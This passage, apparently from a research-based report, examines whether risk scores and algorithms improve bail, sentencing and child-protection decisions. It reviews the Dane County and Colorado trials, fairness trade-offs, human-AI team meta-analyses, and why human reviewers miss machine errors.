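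All these gains come from simulations in which the model replaces the judge. In a real court, a judge may ignore the score or follow it in the wrong cases. The results also do not transfer to the simpler instruments that courts use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that in a Wisconsin bail trial, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions where the two disagreed.

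The judges may have had good reasons that the data don't show. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) therefore designed a test that counts a systematic prediction mistake only when no such reasons could explain a judge's choices. Suppose that a judge releases some defendants from the top tenth of predicted risk, and 40% of them miss court. She also jails some from the bottom tenth, of whom at most 15% would have missed court, based on the records of more lenient judges. If the two groups don't differ in any trait that affects how much she minds each kind of error, no risk threshold can explain both choices, whatever else she knew about the defendants.

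He estimates that at least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases, or about five people, make such mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig get between 20% and 32%, depending on which traits they allow judges to care about, and at least 64% when they count new arrests as well as missed court dates. The worst inconsistencies all concern defendants at the two ends of the risk range, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were, while every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle.

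"At least" means that the test couldn't rule out an innocent explanation for the other judges' decisions. Those judges may still have predicted badly. The test can also overcount mistakes. If a judge is reluctant to jail people with a certain kind of family life, and those people are more likely to miss court, the test may count her mercy as a mistake.

According to Rambachan, decisions improve when an algorithm replaces judges where they make systematic mistakes. But in the report with Ludwig, the algorithm did better than judges only for most of the values they tried for the harm of needless detention. Over a middle range, it did no better or did worse. The results were more ambiguous still when the algorithm replaced every judge, including those not found to make such mistakes. New York changed its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig don't know how far their findings apply to judges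 working under the new rules.

### Laypeople against formulas

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving people and formulas the same past cases. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of defendants to untrained people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. This suggested that courts were gaining little from COMPAS.

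Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then tried three other sets of cases, and the algorithms predicted better than people in all of them. The gap was especially large when participants no longer learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the tie in the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict in practice. Algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions contained more risk factors.

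None of these studies tested judges directly. The participants were laypeople who read a few relevant facts in a standard format and were often paid for accuracy. A judge has experience that they lack, but she also has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments, and the irrelevant material is unlikely to improve her predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the laboratory task unrealistically easy for humans.

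### How predictable are people's lives?

A formula can predict better than officials and still predict badly. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested how accurate predictions from rich data can be. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. The organisers invited other teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

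The teams submitted 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, found that even the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

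The six outcomes from one survey could have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extends the exercise to hundreds of outcomes, with thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and the best models did little better than an extremely simple benchmark. Predictability varied only weakly with the type of outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) suggests that more data may not solve the problem either.

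*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes weak predictions to the data and the way lives unfold more than to the modelling. Years pass between the interview and the outcome, and in that time a parent may fall ill or a family may lose its home. If this explanation is right, an agency shouldn't expect a more powerful model to fix a weak prediction. It might do nearly as well with a short formula that a claimant's lawyer can check by hand.

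A model that predicts poorly for individuals can still rank them usefully, especially at the extremes. When researchers linked child protection referrals in Allegheny County to hospital records, they found that children in the top 5% of risk scores had hospital visits for abuse injuries at a rate of 2.0 per 100, compared with 0.2 per 100 for the lower-scoring half. This tenfold difference is a good reason for caseworkers to see the highest-scoring children sooner, but a poor reason to remove any particular child from home, since about 98 in 100 of them had no recorded hospital visit for abuse injuries.

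### Why one score can't be fair in every sense

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to be labelled low risk. Yet the overall error rate was similar for both groups, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019).

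This pattern can arise even when a score means the same thing for everyone. In both groups in the example below, police later rearrest 60% of people with a high score and 20% of those with a low score. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| High scores | 75 | 25 |
| Rearrests among high scores | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
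| Low scores | 25 | 75 |
| Rearrests among low scores | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positives among those not rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negatives among those rearrested | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to have a high score as a harmless person in group B. Suppose a designer equalises the error rates instead, so that the system flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested and 20% of everyone else in both groups. In group A it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are right. In group B it flags 24 correctly and 14 wrongly, so 63% are right. A judge who treats the flag alike in both groups will therefore be wrong more often about flagged people in group B.

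The general formula shows why no design avoids this. Let b be the base rate, t the share of true cases that the system flags, and f the share of other people that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

If a system has the same true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) for two groups but the base rate (b) differs, the share of flagged people who are true cases must also differ, unless the system flags no true cases or makes no false positives. The same arithmetic applies to judges when they decide whether to jail or release defendants, although their errors are harder to count.

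The choice between these measures depends on whose position one takes. The judge wants a score to mean the same thing whoever has it. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares more about the chance that the system flags people like him. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial instruments predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies reported worse prediction for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that the review used the first kind of measure and that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion. The base rates are also questionable, since a rearrest depends partly on where police patrol.

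### The case against deciding by individual prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, objects to systems that use machine learning to predict what an individual will do and then base a decision about her on the prediction. It argues that these systems fall short even on accuracy, their usual defence, because life outcomes are hard to predict, recorded outcomes differ from the ones that matter, and technical repairs don't remove unequal errors between groups.

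They also argue that a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. Two defendants may each have a 40% chance of missing court, one because he plans to flee and the other because he can't afford the bus. Jail would prevent both absences, but a bus ticket would be enough for the second defendant, and the score doesn't help the judge tell them apart. In a related but more practical paper, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate, for agencies to work through when they consider building such a tool.

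Defenders of risk scores reply that officials also make predictions, and do so less consistently. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York study, describes courts in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Asylum judges also differ enormously in their decisions, even when cases are assigned at random. Officials do not necessarily weigh the whole person, either. In a bail experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described three quarters of the participants' decisions. Unaided judgement can also be unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination.

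This is a good reply where the law requires a forecast. A bail judge has to judge whether the defendant will come back, and without the score she must rely on her own impression. The reply is much weaker where an agency could avoid forecasting. A court can send every defendant a reminder and offer a free ride without first estimating who would otherwise miss the date. Consistency doesn't solve the bus fare problem either, because a consistent rule would have every courtroom in the city jail the man who can't afford the ticket.

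## Do officials decide better with a machine than without one?

Courts and agencies rarely let a formula replace an official. They show her the formula's score and let her decide, so even a score that predicts better than she does helps citizens only if it improves her decisions.

### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers compare human-machine teams with two baselines, the human alone and the machine alone. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it does better than both. If an official alone gets about 70 cases in 100 right, a machine alone about 80, and the two together about 76, the team shows augmentation but not synergy. It gets about six more cases right than the official would alone, but about four fewer than the machine would alone.

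Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the human, the machine and the team performed. On average, the teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

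Hedges' g is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average. If unaided officials get 70 cases in 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means that officials with the machine get about 76 right. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the machine then gets more cases right than a randomly chosen person without it about two times in three. A g of −0.23 means that officials with the machine get about two fewer cases in 100 right than those without it.

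The results depended heavily on whether humans or the machine did better alone. Where humans did better, teams outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the machine did better, teams did worse than the machine (g = −0.54), though still better than unaided humans (g = 0.74). One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the machine. In over 95% of the systems the human made the final decision, so someone who judged the machine's advice badly could make the team's result worse.

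These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and the average loss may not have been stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35). Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Their advantage over humans alone was also larger when the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier review.

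AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second review, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The review also covers only peer-reviewed studies, which usually test models that are no longer the newest. Still, two sets of studies with little overlap show the same pattern.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on crime prediction. People who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm. In another such experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

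For many public bodies, the more relevant comparison is augmentation (whether people decide better with the machine than without it), because the law doesn't let the machine decide alone. But most of these experiments measured performance on a task set by researchers. It takes a trial with real officials and real cases to find out whether fewer defendants face needless bail or fewer children get hurt.

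### The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

At a first court hearing in Dane County, an arrested person either gets a signature bond, which means release without a deposit, or has to post cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the three scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Court commissioners, whom the researchers call judges, may use the scores but don't have to follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

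For two and a half years, a random half of the hearings came with a PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. These come from a single judge, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which reports on a child protection trial discussed below.

The researchers faced a problem called selective labels, since nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves much of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, the judge releases 750 on a signature bond, of whom 150 miss court and 600 appear. With the PSA, she again releases 750, but only 130 miss court and 620 appear. She has wrongly released 20 fewer people and imposed needless cash bail on 20 fewer. The bail figure follows because chance formed the two halves, so each should contain about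 the same number of defendants who would appear if released, and 20 more of them got a signature bond in the second half. The difference between the halves can be estimated even though the total number of needless bail decisions remains unknown.

In the real data the PSA changed little. The judge's decisions matched its recommendations in about 70% of the cases where she hadn't seen them and about 76% of those where she had, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). She moved towards the tool both when it was harsher than she would have been and when it was more lenient. Her error rate did not improve significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. If the PSA only ever moved her towards its recommendations, it changed fewer than six decisions per 100 cases, so it could not have removed more errors than that.

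The tool would have done worse than the judge on its own. No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers calculated its best and worst possible results given the missing outcomes. Despite this uncertainty, they found that the PSA would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, especially on non-white defendants, generally without a detectable drop in wrongful releases.

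This comparison depends on how much weight each type of error gets, as in the threshold rule above. For violent crime, the judge alone was preferable if a needless bail decision was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. Below those values the results were inconclusive, and they didn't show the PSA to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

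Part of the tool's harshness is a policy choice. The formula that produces the recommendation depends partly on how much misconduct a jurisdiction will tolerate, so a more lenient formula could have recommended cash bail less often from the same scores. The trial is therefore clearer evidence against this recommendation than against the scores.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release, then choose bail or release for each defendant. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer, or about a model trained on the county's own outcomes.

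Dane County ended randomization before the trial's final results were reported. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that the county would print a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard summarised its final report four years later, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

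Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems fair for the PSA, but one judge's results can't show how others would respond, and a judge who predicted badly would have had more to gain from the tool.

### The child protection trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning. They look up the family's history, discuss the report and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

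The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, but not the new allegation. Workers learned in training that a child with no history still needed an investigation if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, however low the score.

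The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. It randomly assigned each family to have its scores visible or hidden, and a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. Unlike foster placements, these records don't depend on child protection officials' decisions, and they exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

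With the score available, injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children, and the rate of investigation didn't rise. The p-value for the fall in admissions was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components improved, though none of the changes was significant at the 5% level by itself. The researchers chose the components in advance but not the method of combining them. Other combinations gave similar results, although a simple count of distinct visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100).

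The largest effect was on the worst-off children. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell by 60%, or about 20 fewer children in the group with the score. That result was highly significant, but the researchers hadn't planned the test. In 11% of the cases assigned to the score, a fault kept workers from seeing it, and those children did no better than the control group. This makes it more likely that the score itself caused the improvement.

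### How could a score help teams that didn't follow it?

The chance of an investigation was almost unrelated to a child's score, both in the control group and when teams could see the score. The obvious explanation, that teams began investigating more high-scoring children, is therefore wrong.

But teams that saw the score did choose differently among children with similar scores. When they decided not to investigate a child, hospitals later recorded less harm than when teams without the score made that decision, although the difference was only marginally significant. When they sent an investigator, the investigator found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% for teams without the score. Investigators weren't told the score, so they probably found more injuries because the teams had sent them to different children.

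Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes give this explanation some support. Teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about what was new or urgent, but each increase was only about four percentage points. The reduction in harm also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team had noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes.

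Teams may also have considered what an investigation would achieve. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. A child with a lower score whose mother had just moved in with a violent man might have benefited more.

This account is plausible but hard to confirm, because the researchers can't rule out that the score simply reminded teams to think about family history. In that case, a checklist might have worked as well.

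### Race, and the missing machine-only group

In the control group, teams investigated Black children with low scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with low scores. The gap nearly disappeared when teams could see the score. This result would be important if it held up, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

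Differences in harm also shrank by an estimated 50% to 80% between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off families, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding that they had used their statistical software incorrectly.

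The researchers had to model the comparison with the machine alone. The law requires investigations in some cases whatever the score, so the score alone could not decide them for any group of children. The researchers took the control group and supposed that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the teams had made the same decision, the researchers used the real outcome. Where teams had investigated a child outside that 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the machine. For children in the 30% whom teams had not investigated, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

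Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did better than this imaginary machine, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that humans with the algorithm outperformed either on its own, which goes further than their evidence on child safety. The trial supports the claim that teams with the score do better than people alone (augmentation), and it is a reasonable guess that they also do better than the machine alone (synergy).

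The evidence is stronger on whom the county would investigate, because that question requires fewer assumptions. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers carried out, with no sign that these children would have been correspondingly safer. Requiring an investigation for the highest scores would probably have added little too. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group but only 0.1 above when teams had the score. Teams with the score therefore already seemed to be investigating most of the children such a rule would be meant to protect.

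### When officials override the machine

A trial's average result doesn't show whether the official or the machine was right when they disagreed. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined such disagreements for 62 bail judges. In the 2023 version of their paper, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how they investigated why some judges decided better than others. They collected facts that the algorithm hadn't used from case reports and checked which of them predicted each group's decisions. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups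 had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. This explanation is tentative because there were so few judges, and even fewer good ones.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the sentencing instrument. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and being Black was associated with longer sentences. The first three associations may reflect legitimate views about what a defendant deserves. The association with race is much harder to defend, although it doesn't prove that race caused the longer sentences. The instrument's influence declined over time.

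In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County during a period when a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that something else in the case didn't fit the score.

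Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the same county's decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The score alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, while the workers' decisions led to a gap of 9 points. Interviews suggested that workers considered the whole family situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the comparison doesn't show whether the children whom workers screened out were safe.

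An agency therefore can't tell from its override rate whether its officials are improving decisions. A high rate could come from judges worried about out-of-state addresses or from hotline workers who have noticed a faulty score. To find out, the agency has to compare the outcomes of overridden cases with the outcomes of similar cases in which the official followed the machine.

### Why the two trials came out differently

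| | Dane County | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One judge | A team of about five |
| What the tool showed | Three scores and a recommendation | A score for each child |
| What the tool summarised | Nine factors, mostly criminal history | Several hundred facts, mostly past contact with child protection |
| Did officials have to follow it? | No | No |
| What researchers measured | Whether bail decisions fitted defendants' behaviour | Children's hospital visits |
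| Main result | No significant gain in accuracy | Less hospital-recorded harm |

Officials in both places had information that the tool lacked, but the tool saved more work in Colorado, because a family's history may be scattered over years of records, while a judge can read nine factors in a minute. The Colorado workers also knew exactly what the score left out, because it never included the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers should sometimes give an algorithm less information than its users have, so that the users know what to contribute.

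A study of college advisers also suggests that staff use information the algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers received software alerts about struggling students. They tested whether students with the same recorded characteristics but different later results had received different help. If advisers know nothing beyond the record, and their help has no effect, the help given to such students should be unrelated to their later results. Two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were of a type that was related to later results, and the advisers' notes mention money trouble and personal circumstances.

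The test can't prove that advisers chose well, because the help itself could have changed the results. The programme as a whole raised the graduation rate at Georgia State by seven percentage points, but it had no significant positive effect at any of the other ten institutions where it ran. An agency that buys the same software may not get the same result.

Group discussion could also help explain the difference. A worker who misreads a score has to persuade four colleagues, while a judge sitting alone has nobody to correct her. But the Colorado trial can't test this directly because no workers decided alone, and the benefits for child safety weren't detectably greater in larger teams. Voluntary use can't explain the difference, since neither tool was binding, though it may have helped the Colorado workers treat the score as a prompt rather than as the decision itself.

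The kind of decision probably also matters. A county that can visit only three families in ten gains from better choices about which families to visit, even if its general policy stays the same. A judge doesn't face the same limit, because there is no fixed number of signature bonds to give out.

The two trials also measured success differently. The Wisconsin study measured whether the judge gave cash bail to the right people, so it would have missed any benefit from using the scores to decide who needs a reminder or supervision. The Colorado study measured what happened to children afterwards, whatever the reason. The results may also differ by chance, because the main Colorado result only just passed the usual test of significance and nobody has yet replicated it. Grimon and Mills mention a similar trial in another child protection agency, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small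 to detect effects on children.

### How much less harm?

The Colorado trial is the best evidence here that a risk score can reduce serious harm to citizens. The score mainly benefits children whom officials might otherwise have left in danger. The trial provides much less evidence about harm from the state's own actions. The hospital index doesn't include a parent's distress at an unnecessary investigation or a child's distress at leaving home. About 2% of the children entered foster care during the trial, too few to show whether the score prevented or caused removals. If the score had changed removals by 15%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

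The Wisconsin trial found no significant reduction in needless cash bail. Cash bail is also only an indirect measure of detention, because some defendants pay it and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in jail on an immigration hold or another court's order. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools in criminal justice and found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. Viljoen's team rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias, so the reductions may partly reflect other court reforms introduced at the same time.

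A county that wants to find injured children sooner therefore has one promising trial as evidence, and would do well to repeat it with its own staff. There is no comparable result for courts that hope to jail fewer harmless people by showing judges the PSA.

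## Why do human reviewers miss machine errors?

A tool that improves decisions on average will still be wrong about some people, and agencies usually rely on the official using it to catch those errors. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision for decades in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and found that even experts who are trying hard do it badly. Much of what they learned applies to a caseworker reviewing a fraud flag.

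### Acting on bad advice and missing what isn't flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine fails to flag (an error of omission). A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a benefit because a system has matched the claimant to someone else's wages, even though the payslip in the file shows a different date of birth. A hotline worker makes an error of omission if she sets aside a report with a low score even though the caller described bruises.

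Errors of omission are harder to correct, because nothing prompts anyone to look at the case again. When a system selects the cases for review, the official can't catch errors in the cases it leaves out.

In a study of live facial recognition in London, police officers made errors of commission, judging the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green (2021) cites this study in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, along with research showing that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

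Even a correct score can mislead an official. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Green adds that people do this without realising it, so a judge may sincerely say that the score made no difference.

### When errors are rare

If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day, with two minutes for each, and 1% of the machine's outputs are wrong, she encounters two errors a day and is right to agree with the other 198 outputs. She therefore gets little practice at spotting errors, and if nobody tells her which ones she missed, she can't learn from them.

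In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Case files are more varied than a control panel, but a similar problem arises when the system is nearly always right, because people start to assume it will be right next time and turn their attention to other work. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

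Rare errors also make it hard for a reviewer to do more good than harm. Suppose that two of 200 outputs are wrong, and that she catches one of them but mistakenly overrides 1% of the 198 correct ones. She would remove one error and add about two. If both kinds of error count equally, her review helps only when she is more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. If 20% of the outputs were wrong, the threshold would be four times.

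More diligence alone won't stop reviewers from missing errors. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer can check 20 files a day. If she chose them at random, she would come across about one error in a five-day week. An agency that sets a target of 200 cases a day has in effect decided that most outputs will go through without anyone comparing them with the evidence.

Bainbridge also warned that skills fade when people stop using them, so the person who must step in when the machine fails may no longer know how. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some evidence from four Polish endoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced an AI aid, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients could explain part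 of the fall. A caseworker who reads only summaries of interviews could lose her skill in a similar way, but she would find it harder to notice because most agencies have no detection rate to compare.

### The personal cost of disagreeing

An official may also spot a probable error and let it stand. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with high risk scores and believes, correctly, that only five would commit a crime if released. If she releases all 100, those five will do so, and their files will show that she was warned. If she jails all 100, she jails 95 people needlessly, but nobody can tell which 95, because a jailed defendant can't show how he would have behaved. People can therefore trace a mistake to her only when she overrides the score.

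Agreeing with the machine may also feel less like a decision than overriding it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Some agencies also require a written justification or a supervisor's approval for each override. These rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreement the quickest way to finish a case.

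If blame drives the behaviour, judges should override lenient recommendations more readily than harsh ones. This fits the evidence Green collects from several US jurisdictions, where judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. The judges may have had other reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge, but the pattern suggests that the same official can rely too much on high scores and too little on low ones.

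### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following machine advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

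Participants in the first two experiments didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice, machine or person, made no significant difference.

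The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier effect may also be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living. A single experiment can't separate the two explanations.

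Court records provide some support for selective adherence outside the laboratory. Green cites studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Some of those differences could have legitimate causes, because a score doesn't include everything relevant to a decision. If they don't, judges are bringing back a bias that using the same score for everyone might have reduced.

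### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

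In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the two rates were almost identical. As in the Dutch experiments, whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference in either group.

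Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets also took part later, in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were better at the task too, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing may be right to take advice, but practice scores didn't predict who followed bad advice once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

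Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures may be too high. They describe the trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, about 520 and about 1,580. The "rejections" may therefore include cases in which participants kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

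Neither experiment provides much evidence about how a reviewer performs on her 150th file of the day. In ten rounds with frequent errors, participants had no time to grow bored or come to trust the system. The aircraft study also couldn't measure errors of omission. Its participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which Green lists among the few steps known to improve human use of algorithms, so officials who see the score first may be easier to sway.

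### A second check that wasn't independent

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, Kashmir Hill's 2020 New York Times investigation, describes what followed. A security contractor watched the shop's surveillance video and sent a copy to the police. The state police ran a still from the video through a face-search system, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man living in a nearby suburb. The report on the match warned that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

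A person checked the software's match before the police arrested Williams, although Green writes that they arrested him solely because of the match. Detectives showed the security contractor a line-up of six photographs, including his, and she picked him out. But she hadn't been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the same video, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same poor image.

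The line-up also couldn't correct the software's mistake. Williams's photograph was in it because the software had found him similar to the man in the video. Even if he wasn't the thief, he was likely to look more like the thief than the other five did.

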